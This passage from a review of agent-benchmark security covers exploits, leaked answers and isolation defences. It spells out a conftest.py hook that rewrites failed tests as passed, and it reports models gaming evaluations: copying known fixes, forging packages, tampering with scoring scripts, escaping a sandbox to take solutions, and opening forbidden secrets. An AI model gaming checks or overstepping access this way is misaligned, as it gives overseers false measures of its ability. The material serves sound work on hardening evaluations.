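The team also wrote the Agent-Eval Checklist, which is narrower than the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and focuses on attacks. It recommends running the evaluation code outside the agent's container, accepting output only in a fixed format, and never executing that output as code. It also recommends confirming that the scoring program calls the checks it defines, and keeping crashed tasks in the total when calculating a score. Another item is to consider, for each input the scoring function reads, what would happen if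 the agent controlled it. This works well as a general method for listing what the agent can read or change.

A catalogue of past flaws won't cover everything. Zheng and colleagues gave BenchJack and their own system, BenchShield, the same task files and counted how many of the exploit chains confirmed by annotators each found. Over five attempts on Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack found 23% of the complete chains and BenchShield found 77%. On ClawsBench, where one weakness kept recurring, BenchJack found 94% and BenchShield found 100%.

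The comparison probably favours BenchShield, because Zheng and colleagues switched off BenchJack's exploit-building stage and translated its findings into BenchShield's categories before scoring them. However, two members of the BenchJack team, Wang and Dawn Song, also co-wrote BenchShield, so the comparison did not come from a rival team. Even BenchShield identified an exploit's specific channel in only 43% of cases on Terminal-Bench 3. An evaluator can use the eight classes to look for omissions, but should still trace the path for each benchmark.

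### One configuration file in SWE-bench

The best-known exploit of this kind needs only one small file and works on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

1. The agent submits a patch, which is a list of changes to the project's files. The patch adds a file called conftest.py to the project's top folder and need not repair anything.
2. The grading program applies the patch to a fresh copy of the project in a new container.
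3. It restores the official test files, which undoes any changes the agent made to them. The reset covers only the files named in the official test patch, so the agent's new file stays in place.
4. The grading program starts pytest, a widely used test framework for Python. Pytest automatically loads any file with this name that it finds in the project, because developers use such files for settings that several tests share.
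5. The file registers a function that pytest calls each time it prepares the report on a test. This function changes the result to "passed" and deletes the error message.
6. Pytest writes the altered results to a log. The grading program reads the log, finds a pass for every required test and records the bug as fixed.

The official tests are intact and fail as they should, but they appear in the log as passed. A fresh container doesn't help, because the patch carries the file into it. Comparing the test files with the originals wouldn't reveal the problem either. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the grading program's own code contains a note that a patch can print passing lines, but the program catches this only if the test command also ends with an error.

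The file belongs under the submitted artifact on the evaluator's list, although it affects the checking scripts. The evaluator would find it by asking which files besides the tests pytest loads from the project folder. Honest developers also create files with this name, so finding one in a patch doesn't prove that an agent cheated.

### The audit of ten benchmarks

The Berkeley team audited ten popular benchmarks with BenchJack, which directs a coding agent, here Claude Code. The coding agent first maps how the benchmark runs, where it keeps its answers and where the verifier takes in anything the tested agent produced. It then searches for each of the eight flaw classes and must cite the file and line that support each finding. Next it writes an exploit and runs it on the whole benchmark or, if that would be too expensive, on a sample of tasks. A final check reviews the exploit and records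 only the tasks that the exploit passed.

The exploits were supposed to use only what a model under test could see and do. BenchJack had to start each benchmark through its official program and couldn't change the benchmark before the run. It replaced the model with a stand-in that sent prepared replies through the normal agent software, with no more tools than the benchmark's own agents have. It also wasn't allowed to use memorised answers, download files to cheat or rely on mistakes by the person running the test.

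| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks passed by the exploit | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 500 of 500 | Trusted output |
| SWE-bench Pro | Fixing software bugs | 731 of 731 | No isolation, trusted output |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 | No isolation |
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 17 of 17 | No isolation, trusted output |
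| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 369 of 369 | Trusted output |
| WebArena | Using websites | 812 of 812 | Shipped answers, weak matching |
| NetArena | Managing computer networks | 5,000 of 5,030 | Running text as code |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 | Shipped answers, logic gaps |
| SkillsBench | Applying specialised skills | 79 of 88 | No isolation |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | Running text as code |

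The exploits reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On AgentBench, the exploit passed every task in the database section but none in the other sections. The SkillsBench exploit missed nine tasks because their containers failed to load, so these misses don't show that those tasks were harder to exploit.

Two of these results seem to stretch the rules. On WebArena, BenchJack's stand-in for the tested model also intercepted requests to the model that judges some replies, and answered "correct". A real agent that can only browse websites couldn't do that, so the full score overstates what it could achieve by this method. The MLE-bench exploit downloaded the original Kaggle data to rebuild the hidden answers, which seems to conflict with the ban on downloading files to cheat. Neither problem affects the SWE-bench Verified result, where the agent only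 needs to submit a patch.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks, but the count is a poor measure of how much of each benchmark was open to attack, because most flaws affected either a single task or every task. Gaps in the scoring logic and cases where the verifier ran the agent's text as code were numerous, but they usually needed a different exploit for each task. Isolation flaws were fewer, but each tended to apply throughout a benchmark because all its tasks used the same containers and grading program. For example, an agent could submit the same configuration file for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks without reading the bug reports.

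The main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks was either missing isolation or misplaced trust in output, so it makes sense to list the shared grading system before the individual tasks. The team's later repair attempts were also least successful where the agent and verifier shared an environment.

The same group had published an audit of eight benchmarks a month earlier. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the group's exploit agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth, again without solving a task. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld. In the later audit, the group's exploits passed every OSWorld task. So a partial score from an audit is better read as a minimum, because someone with more time or another idea may get further.

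### Whether agents use the openings

An auditor's exploit doesn't show that a model would use it in an ordinary test. The auditor has read the benchmark's source code and is trying to break it, while the agent usually has a task description and some reason to do the task. The BenchJack team acknowledges that it did not test whether leading models use these exploits in normal runs, and that a model might find some of them hard to construct. Even models that are trying to cheat may find fewer exploits than BenchJack did. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), three leading models attacked Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found working hacks for 13 of its 89 tasks.

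The team replies that models already hack their evaluations without being told to. Buntz reports that the team cites METR's findings of this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team also argues that benchmark maintainers shouldn't wait for evidence that an agent has exploited a flaw, because the flaw can go unnoticed until then, and by that point the scores may be wrong.

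This is a good argument for closing openings before a test, but it doesn't show whether an existing score is inflated. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same customer. In one run, the agent built a program that matched the records. In another, it downloaded the hidden labels from a public website and submitted groupings copied from them. Both runs of this exposed task received full marks.

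*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) also distinguishes what a benchmark permits from what models do. Among the passed SWE-bench Pro tasks examined in the paper, the cheating rate ranged from 0% for GPT-6 Astra to 73% for Claude Fable 5. Evaluators can use a list of exposures to identify where a score could be false, but they need the run records to determine how many passes were false.

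## Removing the answers from the agent's reach

A stored answer takes less skill to exploit than anything else on the evaluator's list. The agent finds the solution, copies it into its own work and passes without tampering with the verifier. Better tests can't catch this, because the copied work is usually correct.

### Where the answers are

Many coding benchmarks reuse bugs that a project's developers fixed long ago. The evaluator restores the project to its state just before the fix and asks the agent to repair the bug. But the fix still exists, often in several places.

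The nearest copy of the answer may be in the project's own version history, as on SWE-bench Verified. Git, which most software projects use to track changes, stores each change as a commit, and restoring an earlier state doesn't delete the later commits. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how this affected a coding model that their company, Poolside, was training. The model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no similar gain on other benchmarks. The model was reading the finished solution in the later commits.

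An agent without that history can look up the project on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. It can also download a newer release of the package and read the repaired file. For hacking puzzles from past competitions, it can search for the write-ups that contestants published afterwards.

CAISI found agents using all of these routes in 2025, though rarely. On Cybench, a set of 40 such puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 used an online walkthrough to succeed three times and o3 did so once. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 twice used a newer version of the code. Opus 4 looked at some later commits, but not at the one that fixed its bug. CAISI also found that agents had discovered a Cybench solution accidentally left in a task's configuration file.

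A task's instructions can also contain part of the answer. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and found 22 whose main defect was an instruction that gave away part of the solution or the tests. One instruction specified the function and the block of code to change. The reviewers rewrote it to describe only how the program should behave.

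Similar leaks affect tests that don't involve code. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web to answer medical exam questions. They distinguished three grades of leak: search results that point to the benchmark itself, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, an older set of questions, the agent they studied most closely found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% across the six benchmarks they tested.

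### Answers remembered from training

A model may also know the answer from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task over 15 turns, trying to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the fix, including line numbers, when given only a task's identifier.

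Evaluators need different remedies for answers an agent looks up and answers it remembers. They can prevent lookups by blocking the agent's access to the answers during the run, and auditors can find lookup commands in the trajectory. Blocking access doesn't stop a model from recalling a memorised answer, which may leave no trace. A model can't have memorised a benchmark that appeared after its training ended, but CAISI points out that it can still look up the answers.

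### Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro

By 2026, some agents were looking up the known fix in most of their runs. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit by Cursor, which sells coding agents. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, all at the model's maximum effort setting. It saw the problem and the full trajectory, but not whether the run had passed, and judged whether Claude had retrieved the known fix. It found that Claude had done this in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all 731 runs, Claude found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word, and in 9% it took the fix from the project's history.

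Cursor then repeated the test with the history removed and the internet restricted to package downloads. It did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of bug-fixing tasks in several programming languages:

| Benchmark | Model | Normal score | Sealed score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
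| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6, an older model, also lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored slightly above GPT-5.4 before the environment was sealed and 3.6 points below it afterward.

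Opus 4.8's score dropped much less than its share of retrieved fixes would suggest. If 63% of its passes on SWE-bench Pro used a retrieved fix, those passes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score, yet the sealed score was only 14 points lower. Apparently, the model could fix most of those bugs without the lookup or remembered the fixes from training. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a frontier model that had copied published solutions verbatim on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. A retrieved fix therefore doesn't show whether an agent could have repaired the bug without it.

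Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It developed Composer, which competes with Opus, and Jain uses the audit to argue for benchmarks built from non-public code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Composer 2.5 had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro of any model in the study, so the audit does little to promote Composer, though it may still promote CursorBench. Jain also notes that the size of the drops depends on the prompt, and that the model tried to find the fix more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping.

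Another team's repair of the same benchmark supports the main finding. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, by Pujun Zheng and seven co-authors, closes two channels by blocking code-hosting websites and hiding test files. It also corrects 102 tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes became failures after Zheng's team blocked the leaks, while 15 failures became passes. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in each direction, so the blocking probably caused most of the 186 failures. Some of them may have occurred because agents lost a legitimate source of help.

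Clues that a bug is old can prompt an agent to search for an existing fix. In one of Cursor's runs, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using the copy of the program installed in the container. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. On its own benchmark, Snorkel AI (2026) found signs that Fable 5 suspected it was being benchmarked in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8. It observed that this suspicion tends to accompany a search for an existing solution. Evaluators can at least remove accidental clues, for example by installing program versions from the time of the bug.

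### Cutting the history

Cursor deletes a project's entire history before the agent starts, replaces it with a single commit, and restores the original only for scoring. This is simple and thorough, but the agent also loses the earlier commits, where an engineer might look to find out why the code is written as it is.

Rajendhran, in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, describes a more selective cleanup at Superconductor, a company that builds benchmarks from a software team's own completed work. The cleanup keeps every commit up to the starting point and removes whatever could lead to a later one. Deleting the other branches isn't enough, because Git also keeps tags (names attached to particular commits), a log of where each branch used to point, and commits that no branch refers to any more. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the other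 branches but kept tags that might lead to the solution.

Superconductor introduced the cleanup after auditing 339 runs on ten tasks from its own code. In 49 of those runs, the agent had retrieved the original solution. It reused the solution directly in 32 runs and relied on it without direct copying in the other 17. All 339 agents had run Git commands, so using Git did not by itself indicate cheating.

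The company also blocked GitHub, and its audit of the new runs found no use of later commits. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth. Rajendhran's article promotes Superconductor's benchmarking service, but its warning is useful to anyone who expects tasks from a company's own code to be safe, because those tasks also leak their answers if the agent can still reach the finished work.

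### Restricting the network

Poolside tried blocking GitHub, but this was awkward because the software that set up the agent and ran the verifier also needed GitHub to install packages. Agents also had good reasons to use the site, such as reading the source code of a project's dependencies, and Poolside didn't want to discourage that. The block was still effective on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. But some agents then searched web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries (public collections of installable software), though not all of these searches succeeded.

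Dan and colleagues avoid the setup problem by changing the network rules during the run. The container has open internet access during setup, can reach only the model's own address while the agent works, and gets open access again for the verifier, because some tasks download packages during testing. They also turn off web tools that run outside the container, where its network rules don't apply. They had reason to restrict access, since with the network open, Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the project it was working on in 25 of them.

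Strict rules also cause problems. When agents couldn't download a package they needed, some forged one, for example by editing the container's store of downloaded packages. The forgeries passed in the agent's container and failed only when Dan and colleagues graded the work in a fresh one. The agent also can't read documentation or other packages' source code online, which makes the test less like ordinary work.

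Cursor lets agents install packages but do nothing else online. Jain calls this a best-effort control, and a package registry can itself contain the answer. In CAISI's logs, o3 used an ordinary package installer to get the latest version of a library and then read the repaired code. Evaluators can close this route with a private mirror, their own copy of the registry, if they leave out every release that contains the fix. But they have to build the mirror and test each task against it. If it lacks a package that a correct solution needs, the verifier may reject honest work.

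Some tasks require internet access. One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to download a video of the text game Zork and write down the player's moves. Adams and colleagues point to a run in which GPT-5.4 instead searched a speedrunning website for the list of moves. Blocking that website would help only until the agent found another. Luo and colleagues also found that agents could reach a sealed answer by a different route.

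The restrictions also have to hold when the model under test tries to get around them. OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of its models escaped an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and took test solutions from the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets.

### Writing new tasks

Network restrictions can't remove answers that a model memorized during training. On Dan and colleagues' repaired set of 642 tasks, Opus 5 passed 99.4% with network access only to its own model. All the fixes were public before the tested models existed, so the score may reflect memory as well as skill.

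One response is to keep collecting recent bugs. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automatic system that continuously gathers tasks from GitHub. A model can't have memorised a fix that developers wrote after its training ended. But if the fix is already public, the agent can still look it up, so the evaluator also has to block access to it.

Tasks written from scratch have no published fix for the agent to find. DeepSWE, a benchmark from Datacurve, has 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, the tasks were never added to the projects, and agents work on them without internet access. Each task needs a hand-written verifier, whereas a benchmark built from old bugs can reuse the developers' tests.

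OpenAI describes privately written tasks as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. In February 2026, it recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation that July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models.

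Repairing an old benchmark also takes a lot of work. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers for a total of 404 hours and repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, mostly for faults other than leaked answers. For a widely used benchmark, this may still be less work than starting again, but the fixes remain public.

New tasks also lose their advantage if someone publishes the solutions. Jain describes an agent that found a copy of SWE-bench online, with the hidden tests and the reference fix. Keeping the solutions private reduces this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tasks are fair.

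### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

Engineers often look things up, and one who knew of a published fix would usually waste time by writing another. Failing an agent for finding the fix may therefore seem unfair.

Whether it is unfair depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose a shop's refund form is broken, and a newer release of the shop's software already fixes it. If the evaluator wants to know whether the agent can get the shop working again, finding and installing that release is a good solution, perhaps the best one. But it provides almost no evidence of whether the agent can diagnose and fix a fault that nobody has fixed before.

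CAISI judges a lookup by the situation the test is meant to imitate. An engineer working on a new bug can't look up the later fix, so an agent that does has help it wouldn't have in practice. Jain accepts that some evaluations should leave the history and the internet open, because they test how well an agent uses everything around a real project. But most people read a SWE-bench score as a measure of the ability to fix bugs, and an agent that passes by copying a fix hasn't shown that ability.

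The same reasoning applies to the medical questions. A research agent is supposed to search, and the questions test whether it can work out a diagnosis from what it reads about a disease. It doesn't show that skill if it finds the exam question online with the answer printed underneath.

Other cases are harder to classify. In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called path-tracing-reverse, Poolside's agent looked for similar problems and found smallpt, a published program, on its author's website. The agent took inspiration from smallpt, which was not a direct copy of the task. Adams and colleagues wouldn't dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill. Blocking web access would have prevented the agent from showing that skill.

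The evaluator can settle many such cases in advance by stating in the criterion which sources the agent may use, and telling the agent. Poolside added a sentence to its SWE-bench Pro prompts that forbade using online solutions specific to the task or copying from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on a version of its model especially prone to reward hacking, this reduced the behaviour but didn't stop it. Adams and colleagues still thought the sentence was useful, because an agent given a clear rule can't be excused for copying because the task was vague, so they could fairly penalise it.

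## Separating the grader from the agent's workspace and submission

An agent that can't find the answer may still be able to interfere with the grading. This is hard to prevent on coding, terminal and machine-learning tasks, because the verifier usually has to run something the agent wrote.

### What a shared container passes on

In many benchmarks, the verifier runs in the same container the agent worked in. In the broken refund form example, suppose the evaluator copies a clean test script into the container after the agent finishes. The script still uses the container's programming language installation, libraries and database, and an agent with administrator rights could have replaced any of them. A program that the agent left running can also change the result during the test or just after it.

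In FrontierSWE, the agent could write the score file in advance. According to the BenchJack paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), the agent didn't need the check to crash, because a doctored copy of the language interpreter could write the same score again.

### Remedies in order of strength

The remedies below run roughly from weakest to strongest, and a careful design combines several of them.

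| Remedy | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Restore known files before grading | Edits to those files | New files, replaced programs, running processes |
| Lock files against the agent | Direct reading or editing | Changes to anything left unlocked |
| Grade in a fresh container | Everything the agent left behind except its submission | Anything the submission carries |
| Rebuild the program from source | Doctored or borrowed ready-made programs | Source code that misbehaves when it runs |
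| Run submitted code with few rights | Writing the score or reading expected outputs during grading | Results that satisfy a weak check |

*Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, isolated the protected test files and restored them so that an agent's edits could not affect the score. Restoration reverses only the changes that the evaluator anticipated. It doesn't stop the SWE-bench exploit that adds a configuration file, because there is no original to restore.

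Locking the task files has a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues took 178 benchmark tasks on which agents had reward hacked and determined which recorded exploits each protection would have prevented. Among tasks where agents had gained control of something the verifier trusted, making the task files read-only would have blocked the exploit in about a third, and running the agent without administrator rights would have done so in roughly half. Most of the exploits that read-only files would not have blocked used altered libraries, substitute programs, running services or the submission itself.

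Locking can also interfere with the task. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) acknowledges that hacking is easier with administrator rights but recommends granting them anyway, because working around permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. It relies instead on copying test files into the container just before the tests run. This hides the tests from the agent but doesn't protect the programs that run them.

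### Grading in a fresh container

Grading in a fresh container removes most of these problems. Harbor (2026), a common framework for running agent tasks, introduced this option in May 2026. The task's author lists the files to be graded, and Harbor copies only those into a second container that the agent has never used, where the verifier runs. Harbor's *environment variables* documentation now marks this separate verifier as the default. However, the verifier can no longer inspect processes running in the agent's container, so if a task is to set up a web server, the verifier has to start the server from the files it receives.

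Zheng and colleagues estimate that a separate verifier would have closed the recorded exploit routes in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. That range covers four kinds of exposure: protected information the agent can see, verifier files it can control, undeclared material that enters the check, and scores read from a source the agent can write to. The estimate covers only whether the recorded exploits would still work, not whether an agent would find new ones.

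Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, did let the attackers try again. They automatically moved the grading of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into fresh containers and had three models attack the tasks before and after the change. Some attackers had no help, some had hints about publicly known exploits, and some could read the verifier's code. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded:

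| Attacking model | No help | Hints about known exploits | Could read the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 19.9% | 88.2% → 3.9% | 82.4% → 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 30.1% | 95.4% → 18.3% | 99.3% → 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 19.9% | 23.2% → 3.3% | 83.3% → 78.4% |

The success rate fell most for attackers given hints, probably because the hints described exploits that no longer worked and may have distracted them. It barely fell for attackers that could read the verifier, because they could pass without tampering with it by preparing a submission that exploited whatever it failed to check. A fresh container alone therefore gives little protection if the agent knows how the grading works, which is the safest assumption for a published benchmark.

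One problem was that the automatic method copied too much. It started from the files that a reference solution had changed and usually included the whole working folder. In one task, a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, the submitted folder included test files that replaced the real ones in the new container. Zeng and colleagues' repair procedure first narrowed the transfer to the one file containing the fix. The separation did not visibly harm honest work. Ordinary solve rates rose slightly for all three models, although the researchers had chosen tasks that a model could still solve after the move.

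Some evaluators grade with a program that must inspect the agent's workspace. *sudo L7* takes the grade directly from the grading program's output, never from a file the agent could modify, and compares the program's digital fingerprint with that of the official release.

### Limiting what submitted code can do

On the refund task, the verifier has to start the repaired shop, so it runs the agent's code even in a fresh container. If that code has the same permissions as the test script, it can write "pass" to the result file or look up the expected amount.

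Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, runs submitted code in a restricted area that contains only the code and the language interpreter. Only the administrator account can read the hidden test cases and the scoring program. Each test case runs in its own process, which returns only the answer, so the scorer can't treat other text printed by the agent's code as a result.

Two submissions that Zheng and colleagues describe show why these limits matter. One task was to write a program that plans the movements of a two-legged robot. The submission changed the verifier's model of the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which would let almost any movement pass the physics checks. Another task was to write a program that marks mathematics answers. The submission contained the answers to the visible examples, and for other questions it searched the memory of the program calling it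 for the expected verdict. Making the robot model read-only would have prevented the first exploit, and keeping the expected verdicts in a separate process would have prevented the second. In both cases, a log of the agent's actions in its workspace would have shown only ordinary file edits, because the interference happened later, when the verifier ran the submission.

### Protecting the score and the test data

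A machine-learning evaluation has to protect both the program that computes the score and the held-out test data. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested the two protections separately on three tasks: predicting credit risk from tables, classifying images and classifying the sentiment of text. The agent could edit any file in its workspace, including the script that evaluated its model.

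The benchmark measures two kinds of compromise. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes how the score is computed or reported. In train/test leakage, the training program reads held-out data or labels. To detect tampering, the researchers checked whether the evaluation script had changed and compared the reported score with a reference score. To detect leakage, they logged which files the training program opened.

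They ran scripted attacks under four access conditions, with 120 runs per condition for each of two models. The success rates were the same for both models:

| Access condition | Tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| A clean outside copy computes the score | 0% | 100% |
| The training program can't read test files | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

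The results are so clear-cut because each defence targeted one of the two scripted attacks. They support the claim that neither defence can replace the other more strongly than the claim that both together would stop an inventive attacker.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents told only to improve the score. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of the runs, and the attempts succeeded whenever the workspace copy computed the score but never when the clean outside copy did. The 50% figure pools two agent designs, so one of them may account for most of the attempts. The models were also small and old (TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5), and a weak model may rewrite an evaluation script out of confusion. The log showed no leakage by these agents, but it can miss files opened through a separate process.

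Scoring with the clean copy increased these agents' median running time by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, both protections together added about 2%, and the detectors raised no false alarms.

When an agent submits predictions, the evaluator can keep the test labels out of the agent's container. *OpenFinGym* (2026), a set of finance tasks, gives the agent the test inputs, while a process on the host computer holds the labels, receives the predictions and returns the scores. If an agent can submit repeatedly, the evaluator should also limit the number of attempts, because changes in the score can reveal the labels.

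Separation is harder when the agent submits a program that the evaluator must run on the test data. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) turned published papers into 210 research tasks. Its evaluator loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before running the submitted code. The agent still reached held-out material or another run's graded record in 22 of 480 series, each consisting of three working sessions. The researchers acknowledge that some tasks had left other grading materials accessible. Excluding the 22 series changed no model's median score by more than 0.006 on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 1 is the target. A model identified these cases from the transcripts, so it could have missed access that the transcripts didn't record.

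### A worked design in Multi-step SWE

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) combines most of these remedies. Its benchmark has 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent keeps building on its own code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the Lua language and updates it from version 5.1 to 5.5. The evaluator can't discard the agent's workspace between steps, so a separate container grades a copy of it after each step. The designers treated all submitted code as potentially hostile, attacked their own early verifiers to find weaknesses, and set out to block four kinds of shortcut.

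The most direct reward hack is tampering with the grader. In a file-server task, a background process changed the recorded score to a pass. In a Java task, a fake test runner reported every test as passing. The verifiers now ignore prebuilt programs in the workspace and rebuild everything from source. They build and run the agent's code under an account that can neither write the score nor read the expected outputs, and they end the agent's processes before computing the result. A step scores zero if the build fails, too few tests run or grading exceeds its time limit, so an agent gains nothing by preventing tests from running.

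An agent can also return memorised or stored outputs instead of computing them. One attack submission read the expected outputs from disk and passed 62 of 133 cases before the designers restricted access to those files. In a task on speeding up a cryptography library, another submission stored its earlier outputs and returned them when inputs were repeated. This appeared to make one function 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the honest reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call. Where the official tests are public, some verifiers also use altered versions whose answers the agent has never seen.

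An agent delegates the work when it submits someone else's program. In one task that required writing a compiler, a submission hid the official compiler in a compressed file and passed each request to it. The verifier now searches inside compressed files. Verifiers also watch for graded programs that hand work to other processes, and in 56 of the tasks the agent can reach nothing online except the model. For the PHP and Ruby tasks, the verifiers compare the structure of the submitted code with the official source to catch copies with renamed parts. This check might wrongly reject legitimate code that follows the official design closely, and none of these measures stops a model from recalling code it saw in training.

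Isolation doesn't help against the last kind of shortcut, which passes the checks without doing the work. In a task on laying out web pages, one standard value is correct for most elements, so a program that always returned it could have earned a lot of credit. The verifier therefore credits an element only if all its layout values are right. The Lua tests include programs that must stop with an error, because otherwise an interpreter that never reported errors could pass. In a task on upgrading a web application, a submission switched off the warnings about outdated code instead of replacing the code. The verifier now captures those warnings inside the running application, where the agent's settings can't silence them.

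The designers tested each new check against the attack that had prompted it and against the reference solutions. These tests show that the known holes are closed, but *Multi-step SWE* doesn't estimate how many others remain.

### Where isolation stops working

Zheng and colleagues found two problems that none of the isolation measures they examined could remove. First, a verifier may turn a crash or a missing result into a pass. The rule that an incomplete test run scores zero deals with this. Second, a verifier may accept a result without establishing what the evaluator wanted to know. This happened in two runs on Terminal-Bench 3, both of which received full marks from an isolated verifier.

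The first is the invalid Lean proof, which passed because the submission included a setting that turned off the kernel's check. The verifier rebuilt the project from source in its own environment, in line with the stronger remedies, but the rebuild included the same setting.

Keeping the checker's whole configuration on the verifier's side and accepting only the text of the proof would be safer than rejecting submissions that touch this one setting, because another setting might have a similar effect. The evaluator should ask whether a submission can change what a check means as well as the result being checked.

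The second is the telecom run in which the agent copied its customer groupings from downloaded labels. The file was in the right place and the groupings passed all ten tests. A stricter test of the file wouldn't help, because a correct grouping doesn't show where it came from. The evaluator has to block access to the labels or record how the agent obtained its result.

Ghosh takes the second approach. A program outside the agent's reach signs a record of every command, network request and attempt to open a forbidden file, and the verifier computes the score from that record and the final state. One task was to replace a leaked password-like key without opening other services' secrets. In 11 of 24 runs, Claude models opened another service's secrets file while searching for the leaked key. A check of the final state alone would have missed this, because reading a file leaves the services unchanged.

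The software that runs the containers can let an agent bypass restrictions on where it can write. In a case Zheng and colleagues describe, an agent without administrator rights couldn't write to the folder that held the graded output. It found that the service managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a password, and used the service to put a file in the folder. The verifier rejected the file, so the agent scored zero. But every benchmark that uses the same container setup has the same weakness, and its designers wouldn't find it by reading their task files.

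### Tracking what crosses between agent and grader

BenchShield, Zheng and colleagues' system, looks for such crossings before and during a run. Before the run, it reads the task's files and settings and maps what each component can read, change or pass on. It also records which materials belong to the verifier and which files the agent may submit. It then traces the agent's control, protected information, failures and leftovers from earlier runs through the map. If protected information can reach the agent, or the agent's control can reach the source of the score, it reports an exposed path.

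During the run, BenchShield records when the agent sees or changes a resource, when a file crosses to the verifier, when the verifier runs, where the score comes from and what information the system releases. It keeps these events in order so that it can check whether a run followed an exposed path from start to finish. The order matters because agents often do honest work first. In the runs with labelled exploits, the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through.

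The recorded events aren't enough to judge a case like the telecom one, because downloading a file may be legitimate. BenchShield has separate language-model auditors judge such questions, and each sees only the evidence for its own question. The auditors can add a warning but can't change the recorded events. The final verdict is one of four: the run passed the checks, the task had a vulnerability that the agent didn't use, the agent attempted or used a forbidden path, or the evidence was insufficient.

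The researchers tested these verdicts on 144 runs:

| Kind of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no exposure found | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, on an exposed task | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

Zheng and colleagues report that BenchShield was 96% accurate, but this counts only the 126 runs that received a definite verdict. It classified 84% of all 144 runs correctly. It never classified an exploit as a valid run, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents. The test was also more controlled than ordinary use, because the exploit runs replayed recorded attacks and the honest runs used either the reference solution or an agent guided towards an honest solution.

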